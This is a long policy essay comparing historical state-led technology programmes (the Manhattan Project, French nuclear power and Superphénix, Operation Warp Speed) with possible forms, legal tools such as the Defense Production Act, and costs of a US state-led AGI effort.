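Groves kept the programme going for another sixteen months while Congress argued over who should control it. The War Department wanted a commission with strong powers of secrecy and a large role for military officers. The House committee held only one day of hearings on the department's bill. Scientists from the project called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and they lobbied members and asked the public to help. Congress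 turned to a different bill, which put five civilian commissioners in charge, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The new Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. It could hire scientists outside the usual civil service rules, and it owned the production plants and controlled technical information. But the wartime plants it inherited had declined, and the weapons effort languished until the late 1940s. Wellerstein attributes this partly to how little planning officials had done in secret. The commission's tasks in 1947 included reviving Los Alamos and building again at Hanford, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*.

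The same act gave Congress a permanent way to oversee secret work. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Members with access to the secrets could now question the commission in detail, which Engel had not been able to do. The Appropriations Committees also went back to funding an agency whose purpose was publicly known.

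The joint committee lasted about 30 years, far longer than the wartime secrecy. It had almost complete control of atomic legislation, and other members of Congress found it hard to challenge because they lacked the same information. This helped the programme survive, but the committee came to promote nuclear power as well as oversee it. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the commission had the same conflict between these roles, and abolished the joint committee in 1977. The committee's approval of criteria for the Clinch River reactor had helped to block President Carter's attempt to end that project.

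### A utility that borrowed

On 6 March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a large, rapid expansion of nuclear power. France then generated much of its electricity from oil, whose price had roughly quadrupled in a few months. Messmer's government made the decision without a vote in parliament. A commission of officials and industry representatives had done the preparatory work. EDF, which the state had owned since 1946, would build and run the reactors.

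EDF borrowed in France and abroad to build its reactors, and repaid the loans from its customers' bills. Lenders trusted it because the state stood behind it, and by the late 1980s its debt exceeded 200 billion francs. Because the National Assembly did not have to appropriate the construction money each year, a deputy who opposed a reactor could not simply propose removing its funding from the next state budget. The finance ministry still influenced EDF's investment plans and electricity prices.

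The other part of the plan was to build the same reactor many times. One French company, Framatome, supplied reactors based on an American design. EDF ordered them in batches, so engineers and regulators did not have to start again at each site. EDF connected about 15 reactors to the grid in 1980 and 1981 alone.

| Reactor size | Number built |
|---|---|
| 900 megawatts | 34 |
| 1,300 megawatts | 20 |
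| 1,450 megawatts | 4 |

EDF connected all 58 reactors between 1977 and 1999, although it had ordered the first six before Messmer's announcement. They eventually supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Because the reactors shared standard designs, they also shared faults. In 2022 EDF shut several to check for corrosion in their pipes, and its nuclear output fell to the lowest level in more than 30 years.

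#### What the reactors cost

Arnulf Grubler estimated in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010) that the cost per kilowatt of capacity, after inflation, roughly tripled between the French programme's first reactors and its last. The programme is often the main example of a government building nuclear plants cheaply, and his estimate challenges that reputation. If he is right, even a state utility with standard designs and little public obstruction did not learn to build more cheaply.

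EDF had not published what each reactor cost, so Grubler estimated it from the company's total yearly investment. In 2012 France's national audit court published figures based on EDF's own accounts. In 2010 prices, the cost per megawatt rose from about €1.07 million at Fessenheim, the first plant, to €2.06 million at Chooz, then fell at Civaux, the last. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used the court's figures to argue that Grubler had exaggerated the increase. They found that EDF did save money when it repeated a design, and that costs rose when it moved to a larger one.

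The audit figures are better evidence than Grubler's reconstruction. They show that costs still rose as the programme went on, but the increase was closer to a doubling. The critics' explanation suggests that EDF lost savings by changing the reactor rather than by building too many.

Planners in 1974 expected French demand for electricity to keep doubling every ten years, but it did not. By the late 1980s France had more nuclear capacity than it needed and was exporting power. The exports earned money, and the extra reactors later helped keep French emissions low, though Messmer had not ordered them for that purpose. But a utility that could borrow without a yearly vote had less reason to stop building when the forecasts changed.

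### Superphénix and the 1997 election

EDF also owned 51% of the company that built Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt breeder reactor at Creys-Malville, near Lyon. Italian and German utilities held most of the rest. Superphénix was meant to prepare for a uranium shortage, as Clinch River was, but unlike Clinch River it did not depend on an annual appropriation, and it was finished.

Opponents could not vote against the reactor each year, so they protested at the site. In July 1977 a demonstrator, Vital Michalon, died in a clash with police there, but construction continued. The reactor first supplied the grid in January 1986, but a sodium leak, other faults and lengthy arguments over its licence kept it out of service for long periods. In 1994 the government allowed it to restart mainly as a research reactor, and it had its best year in 1996.

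In early 1997 France's highest administrative court annulled the decree that had allowed Superphénix to restart. President Chirac then called an early parliamentary election, which his side lost. The Socialists had agreed with the Greens before the election to close the reactor, and in June the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that the government would abandon it. The Communists, also in his coalition, objected to the loss of jobs. The audit court had estimated the total cost, including dismantling, at about 60 billion francs.

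Borrowing had protected the project's funding, but the project still needed a licence to operate. The government could withhold a new one without a vote, just as it had started the programme without one. Sponsors who avoid parliament can build faster, but a later cabinet can then reverse the decision on its own.

The same government left the ordinary reactors running. They supplied most of the country's electricity, so closing them would have cost every household money, whereas uranium was cheap and few people would notice the loss of the breeder. EDF had shielded both kinds of reactor for 20 years, so the government probably treated them differently in 1997 because the ordinary reactors were more useful.

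Later governments tried to shrink the ordinary reactor programme and then changed their minds. A 2015 law set a target of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity to 50% by 2025. In 2019 President Macron's government moved the date to 2035. EDF closed the two reactors at Fessenheim in 2020, but Macron proposed six new ones in 2022, and parliament dropped the 50% target in 2023. The closures are harder to reverse than the target, because reopening a dismantled reactor is practically impossible. No government has revived Superphénix, and in 2019 France gave up plans to build a smaller breeder reactor in the near future.

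EDF can no longer borrow for new reactors as easily as it did in the 1970s. Its latest completed reactor, Flamanville 3, joined the grid in December 2024, about 12 years late and at several times its original budget. In 2025 the government said that a subsidised state loan would cover at least half the construction cost of the six new reactors. The state would then be financing reactors more directly than it did under Messmer.

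### Buying vaccines before they worked

Warp Speed began in May 2020 with a goal of delivering 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021. Congress had already provided emergency money for vaccines with very little opposition, and the largest relief law passed the Senate 96 to 0 in March. By the end of 2020, Warp Speed had committed roughly $18 billion, mostly for vaccines.

Companies normally wait for trial results before building large production lines, because most vaccine candidates fail. Under Warp Speed, the government paid several companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running. The government would lose the money if a vaccine failed, but people could get a working vaccine months earlier.

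The contracts divided the risk differently. Moderna received about $955 million towards development and trials, and then a contract worth about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed. It agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, which the government would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Like the price guarantees for synthetic fuel, Pfizer's contract would cost taxpayers nothing if the product failed.

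Warp Speed backed six main vaccines, two from each of three technologies. If each of *n* vaccines has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each vaccine had a 30% chance of success, a single vaccine would probably fail, but six independent ones would have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. The six were not fully independent, because a flaw in one technology could affect both vaccines that used it. If each pair succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 66%. Backing three technologies was therefore safer than backing six vaccines that all used the same one.

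Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020 and Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. The first two used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make part of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Warp Speed missed its target for doses, but it helped produce three authorised vaccines in less than ten months. It built on mRNA and coronavirus research that governments had supported for years, and BioNTech, the German company that developed the Pfizer vaccine, had its own public funding.

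#### A success that lost its protection

Signed contracts kept Warp Speed going through the change of president in January 2021, as they later did for the chip grants. The Biden administration dropped the name but kept the contracts and bought more doses.

The agreement in Congress did not last as long. The next large relief law, in March 2021, passed without any Republican votes. In 2022 Congress refused a White House request for another $22.5 billion in Covid funding. By then most adults who wanted a vaccine had received one, and vaccination had become a partisan issue.

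On 5 August 2025 the health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, some of them for influenza and other possible pandemics. It had already cancelled Moderna's contracts for a bird flu vaccine, worth more than $700 million. Kennedy said mRNA vaccines did not protect well against upper airway infections. Many vaccine researchers replied that the vaccines' main benefit was preventing serious illness and death, and that they were the fastest kind to redesign for a new virus.

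President Trump had started Warp Speed and still called it a great achievement. Its success did not protect the later research, partly because the authorised vaccines were already on sale and cancelling experimental ones took nothing away from most people. Federal contracts also normally let an agency stop work for its own convenience, as long as it pays the contractor's costs so far. Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chaired the Senate's health committee, publicly criticised the decision, but the department could carry it out without a vote in Congress.

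### The price of fewer votes

Secrecy gave the Manhattan Project the strongest protection but also had the most serious drawback. The project began as a response to a possible German bomb. By the time the weapon was ready, Germany had surrendered and the target was Japan. Wellerstein argues that secrecy hid this change of purpose, because fewer than a dozen people helped decide wartime policy. Open debate might not have changed the decision, but Congress had no chance to consider whether the project should continue after its original reason was gone.

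Secrecy also slowed some of the work. Groves limited what each scientist could know, which he thought kept them focused on their own jobs. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this rule had delayed the bomb by 18 months because people in different parts of the project could not combine what they knew. Szilard disliked the army's controls and his figure is impossible to check, but other scientists also complained of delays.

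Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks from the Manhattan Project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Soviet spies also passed detailed information to Moscow, so Stalin knew more about the bomb than nearly every member of the Congress that funded it.

The French nuclear program was less shielded, since anyone could see the reactors and protest against them. But people lacked good information about costs and a regular occasion to act on it. Detailed cost figures for each plant appeared in 2012, more than a decade after EDF had connected the last of its 58 reactors. Deputies could have used them in the 1980s, when the country was still deciding how many reactors to build.

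Warp Speed's appropriations were public, but outsiders could not see many of its contract terms. Officials arranged about $6 billion of contracts through a private company that managed a group of defence suppliers, which let them avoid some normal purchasing rules. They later released the contracts with large parts blacked out. They also used about $10 billion from a fund that Congress had created mainly to help hospitals and other health providers. The need for speed probably justified some of this, given how many people were dying each day, but it is harder to justify withholding the terms after the companies had delivered.

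All three arrangements also postponed arguments that a yearly vote would have forced earlier, when stopping was still easy. Protection from that vote let EDF finish 58 useful reactors quickly, but it also let the company finish Superphénix, a breeder reactor whose purpose was disappearing. Its opponents needed an election and a court ruling to stop it, after it had already been built. The Clinch River breeder faced more than a decade of votes, and its opponents stopped it before construction of the reactor itself had begun.

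## Forms a state-led AGI effort could take, and steps taken so far

A state-led AGI effort could divide ownership, funding and decisions between the government and companies as the Manhattan Project, French nuclear power or Warp Speed did, or it could leave companies with more control. The table lists six forms an American effort could take, ordered from most government control to least.

| Form | Who owns the AI | Who pays | Who decides | What Congress must do |
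|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | The government | Taxpayers | Officials | Pass a law to take over the companies, and fund it |
| One merged project | A joint venture of companies and the government | Mostly taxpayers | Managers under government direction | Appropriate the money, and probably relax competition law |
| Commanded private labs | Companies | Companies, with the government paying for what it orders | The president, within legal limits | Keep renewing the Defense Production Act |
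| Large contract programme | Mostly companies | Taxpayers | Agencies set the goals and companies do the work | Appropriate the money |
| Part-ownership | Shareholders, including the government | Taxpayers, or the shareholders who give up stock | The company's board, with government votes if its shares carry any | Pass a law for a compulsory transfer, but perhaps not for a gift |
| Regulation with government support | Companies | Investors and customers, with some subsidy | Companies, within the rules | Pass new rules and fund any subsidy |

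Legal ownership is a poor guide to who controls a project. DuPont ran the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, and a company that owned its AI models might still need government permission for every large training run.

Public ownership faces the highest legal barrier. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act (DPA) originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore probably need a new law, and the government would have to compensate the shareholders.

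### The case for a central project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thinks the labs could work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without becoming government agencies, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government.

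Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't stop a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing its models. He also objects to letting a chief executive command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. Finally, he argues that a single project with a clear lead would be safer because it could wait a few months if tests of a new model gave worrying results, while a company racing its rivals might carry on anyway.

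*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security argument even more strongly, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. But government control doesn't guarantee secrecy, since Soviet spies got detailed information out of the Manhattan Project. A merged project would also put the most valuable secrets in one place. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident a government would do the job well, only that leaving it to start-ups would be worse.

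His budget forecast relies on the early months of Covid, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. That is good evidence that Congress can act quickly in an emergency, but weaker evidence that it would keep paying for years. Much of the Covid money went directly to households and businesses in every district, and by 2022 Congress was refusing to provide more.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The details were closer to a large contract programme in which companies would have kept their labs. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies its highest priority rating. Multiyear contracts would have partly protected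 the effort from yearly funding votes. By December 2026 Congress had not created the programme.

### Apollo as a model

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accept the need for a large national programme but think the commission chose the wrong precedent. They expect AGI, unlike a bomb, to be useful in countless fields, so they think a country would gain more by spreading it through the economy than by restricting it. They also think secrecy would make the public distrust AI, just as they believe the association with nuclear weapons made people distrust nuclear power.

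Their alternative is a public, civilian programme like Apollo. It would pay for education and help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices helped farmers. It would also fund safety research, shared data, new power plants and technical approaches that companies neglect. They put its cost at about 0.4% of GDP, or $100 billion, a year, citing Apollo and the Manhattan Project. In Stine's figures, each of those projects reached 0.4% in its most expensive year, so a programme that spent that much every year would be larger than either.

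Chessen and Martell's proposal would make AGI more like other public services. A single goal, a deadline and a rival helped keep Apollo funded, but this programme would have many goals, no obvious end point, and diplomacy meant to calm the rivalry with China. In those respects it looks more like federal energy research. However, it would bring visible benefits to many districts, which could give it defenders that a secret laboratory would lack.

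### Sharing the project between countries

A "CERN for AI" would be a joint laboratory run by an international organization, with member governments paying for it and choosing its leaders. The idea appeals to people who fear that one country or company could otherwise control AGI. Each member's legislature would still have to approve its share of the money. A treaty could settle how the members divide the cost, but it couldn't ensure that they pay on time. The US Congress, for example, has been late in funding the US share of ITER.

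Speed is probably a bigger problem. ITER's governments took 21 years after the Geneva summit to sign a construction agreement. A new AI laboratory would begin without CERN's established organization and steady income, and it would have to compete for researchers and chips with companies that already have both.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2025) have suggested Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, as another model. Governments reached the first Intelsat agreement in 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit the next year. Votes depended on each member's investment, and the American member began with about 61%. This arrangement made Intelsat acceptable to the United States, which had the best technology, but it also made the members much less equal.

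### The case against a government project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom outlines a model in which one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government could still block unsafe products and require protection against spies, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively.

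Bostrom argues that property law is older and more dependable than an institution invented for AGI, and that wide share ownership would give powerful people a reason to defend it. Rival countries might also have less reason to race if they could buy part of the leading company. He points out that the present system is close to this model, so adopting it would take less political change than the alternatives.

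He also questions whether nationalisation would be fairer, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to almost 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. If they shared control of AGI equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates the Gini coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, ownership of a company open to investors everywhere would be slightly more equal than ownership of a project belonging to one country.

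The comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares with one. If founders' shares made up 1% of the total and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. But the owners of a leading AI company would have to agree to give up their votes.

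Bostrom's model also depends on political promises. Even if a promise not to nationalise an AI company were written into law, a later Congress could break it, just as Congress abolished the Synthetic Fuels Corporation early. Bostrom proposes placing data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the US government broke its promise. That might deter a takeover, but anyone who shared Aschenbrenner's fears about espionage would probably object to foreign data centres and Chinese shareholders.

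Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to a central project for a different reason in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect China to see an American attempt to dominate the world through AI as a threat to its survival and respond with sabotage. A huge, remote data centre would be easy to find. On this view, the Manhattan Project is a misleading precedent because its main rivals did not know enough to attack it. The argument is strongest against a publicly declared race. A private company that came equally close to superintelligence might provoke the same attack, so keeping the government out would not remove the danger.

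### Gradual control

A government can also take control of an industry gradually, by adding one power at a time, a process sometimes called "soft nationalization". Officials might begin by requiring labs to report large training runs. Later they might place inspectors inside the companies, require government approval for new models or customers, and eventually take seats on boards.

This seems more likely than a takeover for practical reasons. Some frontier labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion and supply AI to the rest of the business, so separating them would be disruptive and expensive. Officials who mainly want to stop theft or keep a model away from foreign armies can ask for narrower powers, which do not require a large appropriation.

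Gradual control may therefore avoid the yearly vote almost entirely. But because each step can look minor, Congress may never decide whether it wants the government to direct AI development, a drawback that other forms of insulation share. The main American steps of 2026 fit this pattern better than they fit Aschenbrenner's merged project, although the dates he gave for it have not yet passed.

### What the Defense Production Act lets a president order

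On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January Hegseth had ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree.

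Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the DPA's powers over companies vary greatly in strength. Under Title I, the president can put government orders ahead of everyone else's. The Pentagon uses this power regularly, including for software. If it were used on an AI company, the government would get the same model as other customers, but would get it first.

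Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, therefore distinguishes between two demands that Hegseth might have made.

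The first demand was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that it sold no such product to anyone. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the question is unsettled but that the broad wording of the allocation power favors the government.

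The second possible demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards. This looks much more like ordering a new product, which Congress never clearly gave the president the power to do. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of sweeping claims of executive power based on ambiguous laws. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices protected by the First Amendment, though courts have not settled the point. But the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, which would have given the government a counterargument.

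A president could therefore use the DPA to give a state-led AGI effort priority access to chips, electrical equipment and existing models. It is doubtful that the act could make researchers build a new system to the government's design, but even a weak legal claim can be useful as a threat. Because the act carries criminal penalties, a company would probably obey under protest while it asked a court to intervene, and it might prefer to settle beforehand.

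### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials can use to exclude a supplier from defence work. Rozenshtein had already pointed out the tension between Hegseth's two positions. A DPA order would have implied that Anthropic's technology was essential to national defence, while the designation implied that the company was too dangerous to rely on.

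Two courts then ruled differently on two related designations, each made under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

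The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers, because every company that trains and updates its own models can influence them. If that alone made a supplier risky, the government would have an argument for owning its most important models, or at least for holding copies that the supplier could not change. A later court might, however, limit the reasoning to a company that had openly refused some military uses.

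Congress could have avoided much of this by passing rules for military AI. Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the Pentagon if the law had set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Instead, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about policy through a contract, and judges had to apply laws that Congress wrote for other problems.

### Shares in AI companies

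On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The government had already acquired part of Intel in 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, had just made a much larger proposal.

| Proposal | Size of the stake | How the government would get it |
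|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of the largest AI companies | A one-time tax, paid in shares |
| Reported OpenAI proposal for itself | 1% to 5% | A donation |
| Reported OpenAI proposal for the industry | 5% of each leading company | Transfers by the companies |

Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would take half of AI companies' shares as a tax and put them in a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a seven-member commission that would vote the shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If half the shares are worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion together. Existing shareholders would bear the $7 trillion cost and would presumably fight the tax in court.

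Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, met Sanders soon after the senator announced his plan (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). OpenAI had been discussing a smaller public fund with the White House for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. By July, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give the US government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report described by Moon (2026).

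A 5% stake would give the government a share of profits but little control. It might even weaken regulation, because officials who restricted an AI company would reduce the value of a public asset. In the continuation rule, a public stake would add to *K*, the political damage from stopping. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want a state stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

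The value of the stake is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) compared government investment in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year to a bailout, though it reported that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing at first, but if a company in the fund later ran short of money, the government would face pressure to rescue it.

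David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill, according to a separate Fortune report (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize".

### What the next president could undo

A president can withdraw most of these steps as easily as a predecessor took them. Rozenshtein gives the earlier example of an October 2023 executive order in which President Biden used the information-gathering powers in Title VII of the DPA to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

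| Step | What it rests on | What a later president could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" in military AI contracts | A defence secretary's memorandum | Have it replaced, then renegotiate existing contracts |
| The supply-chain designation | A Pentagon decision under existing law | Have it withdrawn |
| The Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science | An executive order | Revoke the order |
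| Donated shares, if companies hand them over | An agreement with the executive branch | Probably sell them, unless the agreement or a law forbids it |
| Sanders's fund, if Congress creates it | An act of Congress | Nominate new commissioners, but not abolish the fund |

Of the executive steps, a donation of shares to the government would probably last longest. The government would own the shares until it chose to sell them, and a president who disliked the policy might still want the income. But a fund that paid citizens would need approval from Congress, because the executive can't spend the proceeds without an appropriation. Once people received payments, they would have a reason to defend the fund.

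Reversing an order does not always reverse its effects. A company that lost its military customers in 2026 might not get them back in 2029, and one that removed safeguards under pressure might have sold the new model widely by then.

The DPA is an act of Congress, but most of its powers expire unless renewed, and they lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to January 2026, later to September, and then to 11 December through a stopgap funding law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The same law bars the Pentagon from using its stopgap money to start new production, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so it would also hold back a large contract programme.

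A longer renewal of the Defense Production Act may bring tighter limits. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and regulate its use to buy shares. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that, under the bill, the president could give priority to government orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Since presidents declare national emergencies themselves, this limit might be weaker than it appears. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August.

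If the act lapsed again, agencies could not issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They could arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already had a rating. An AGI effort built on DPA orders would therefore have reason to sign broad contracts before the next expiry date.

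## What a frontier AI effort would cost, and what legislatures have provided

A president who used the Defense Production Act to command AI companies would still have to pay for whatever the government ordered. Most of the money would go to chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity to run them.

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of GDP and NASA about 0.8%. If American GDP is about $32 trillion in 2026, the same shares today would be

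0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion

0.008 × $32 trillion = $256 billion

| Yearly amount | Dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI effort at the Manhattan Project's peak share | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| AI effort at NASA's peak share | $256 billion | 0.8% |
| Planned 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $740 billion | 2.3% |
| Federal discretionary spending, about half of it for defence | Roughly $1.9 trillion | 5.9% |

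The company total is the sum of the spending plans reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026): about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Some of this has little to do with AI, since Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery vans. Even if only half went to AI, the four companies would outspend a government effort funded at NASA's peak share.

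A budget of $256 billion would be about 13% of Congress's total discretionary spending, or more than a quarter of the civilian half. The Energy Department, a likely home for such a programme, received $49 billion for fiscal 2026. The whole bill that funds it, along with dams, waterways and nuclear regulation, came to $61.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Adding even the smaller effort, at $128 billion, would triple that total. Appropriators could not cover this by cutting other programmes in the bill, so the effort would probably need a separate law, as Covid vaccines did.

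### How much computing the money would buy

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that an American national project could train an AI model using up to about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Berg and Ho thought this would put the country about two years ahead of the existing trend.

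One of their two calculations starts with money:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, NASA's peak share of GDP in mid-2025, and 80% of it buys hardware.
2. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. This improves by 30% a year, so three years of purchases buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 years at the starting price.
3. The chips train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their top speed.
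4. A less precise number format doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

Berg and Ho's other calculation starts with the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. They projected from the trend in Nvidia's sales that the national stock would equal 27 million H100s, which they thought could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the figure would be nearer 1.9 × 10²⁹ with the speed assumptions in steps 3 and 4. The two methods give roughly the same result with either figure.

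They describe quite different policies, though. In the first, taxpayers buy $732 billion of computing over three years. In the second, the government gathers chips that private investors have already paid for, which depends more on legal power or willing companies than on appropriations. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing under one organization would alone give the largest project four to five times as much computing and bring progress forward by about a year.

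Electricity would be a small part of the bill. The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 that New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this, and that the capacity might cost about $8 billion. They expect the government to use the Defense Production Act to get the equipment ahead of other buyers.

Berg and Ho assume ample political support, so their estimate can't show whether Congress would keep paying. They also admit that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that huge orders would raise prices, and that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one. Their estimate is better read as what the money could buy if nearly everything went well.

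Private spending has also overtaken Berg and Ho's yearly figure. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and their plans for 2026 slightly exceed the $732 billion that Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years. In July 2025 an Apollo-sized budget looked like a way to get well ahead of industry, but by December 2026 it would equal about a third of the four companies' annual spending. The government could still concentrate its computing on one model, whereas the companies divide theirs among rival models and paying customers. But matching the companies' total spending would take nearly 40% of the discretionary budget.

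### Buying, renting or commanding computers

A government that buys chips has full control of them, so it can keep them at a secure site and decide who uses them. It also bears the whole loss in their value as they age. If AI hardware loses its value evenly over four years, as Berg and Ho assume, $200 billion of chips would lose $50 billion a year, about twice NASA's budget, not counting electricity or staff.

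A laboratory with the computing power it had four years earlier would be far behind the frontier, even though replacing that computing power would get cheaper as chips improved. If the government spent a constant sum on chips each year, and performance per dollar rose by 30% a year, its total computing power would eventually grow by 30% a year too. Epoch has used a growth rate of fourfold a year for the largest training runs. To match that by buying chips alone, the government would have to roughly triple its spending every year. Companies can also enlarge a run by training for longer or giving it a bigger share of their chips, and nobody can keep tripling a budget for long. Still, a year of stopgap funding at the previous year's level would hurt a frontier laboratory more than it would hurt most construction projects.

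An AI laboratory that has to keep buying chips is never protected from cancellation by being nearly finished, because *C* in the continuation rule, *pV* + *K* > *C*, does not fall. Unlike a half-built tunnel, however, its chips are useful for other work. If Congress ended the effort after two years, the government could give the machines to scientists or sell time on them. That makes the early spending less risky for taxpayers, but it also makes the effort easier to stop.

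Renting avoids a large first payment and leaves the owner to worry about obsolescence, though the owner will charge for doing so. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent. Using 27 million of them for 100 days would cost

27 million × 2,400 hours × $2 ≈ $130 billion

This is less than a fifth of the cost of buying them over three years, but no supplier has 27 million idle chips, and an order of that size would drive up the price. The government would also need computing for experiments before the run and for using the model afterwards. Renting is more realistic for smaller needs. Renting 100,000 chips for a year at the same price would cost about $1.75 billion.

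If the government used the Defense Production Act to get computers ahead of other customers, the losses to customers who had to wait would not appear in any appropriation. That might make the policy easier to get through Congress and harder for legislators to judge. Taking shares in AI companies would not give the government any computers of its own.

### The Genesis Mission

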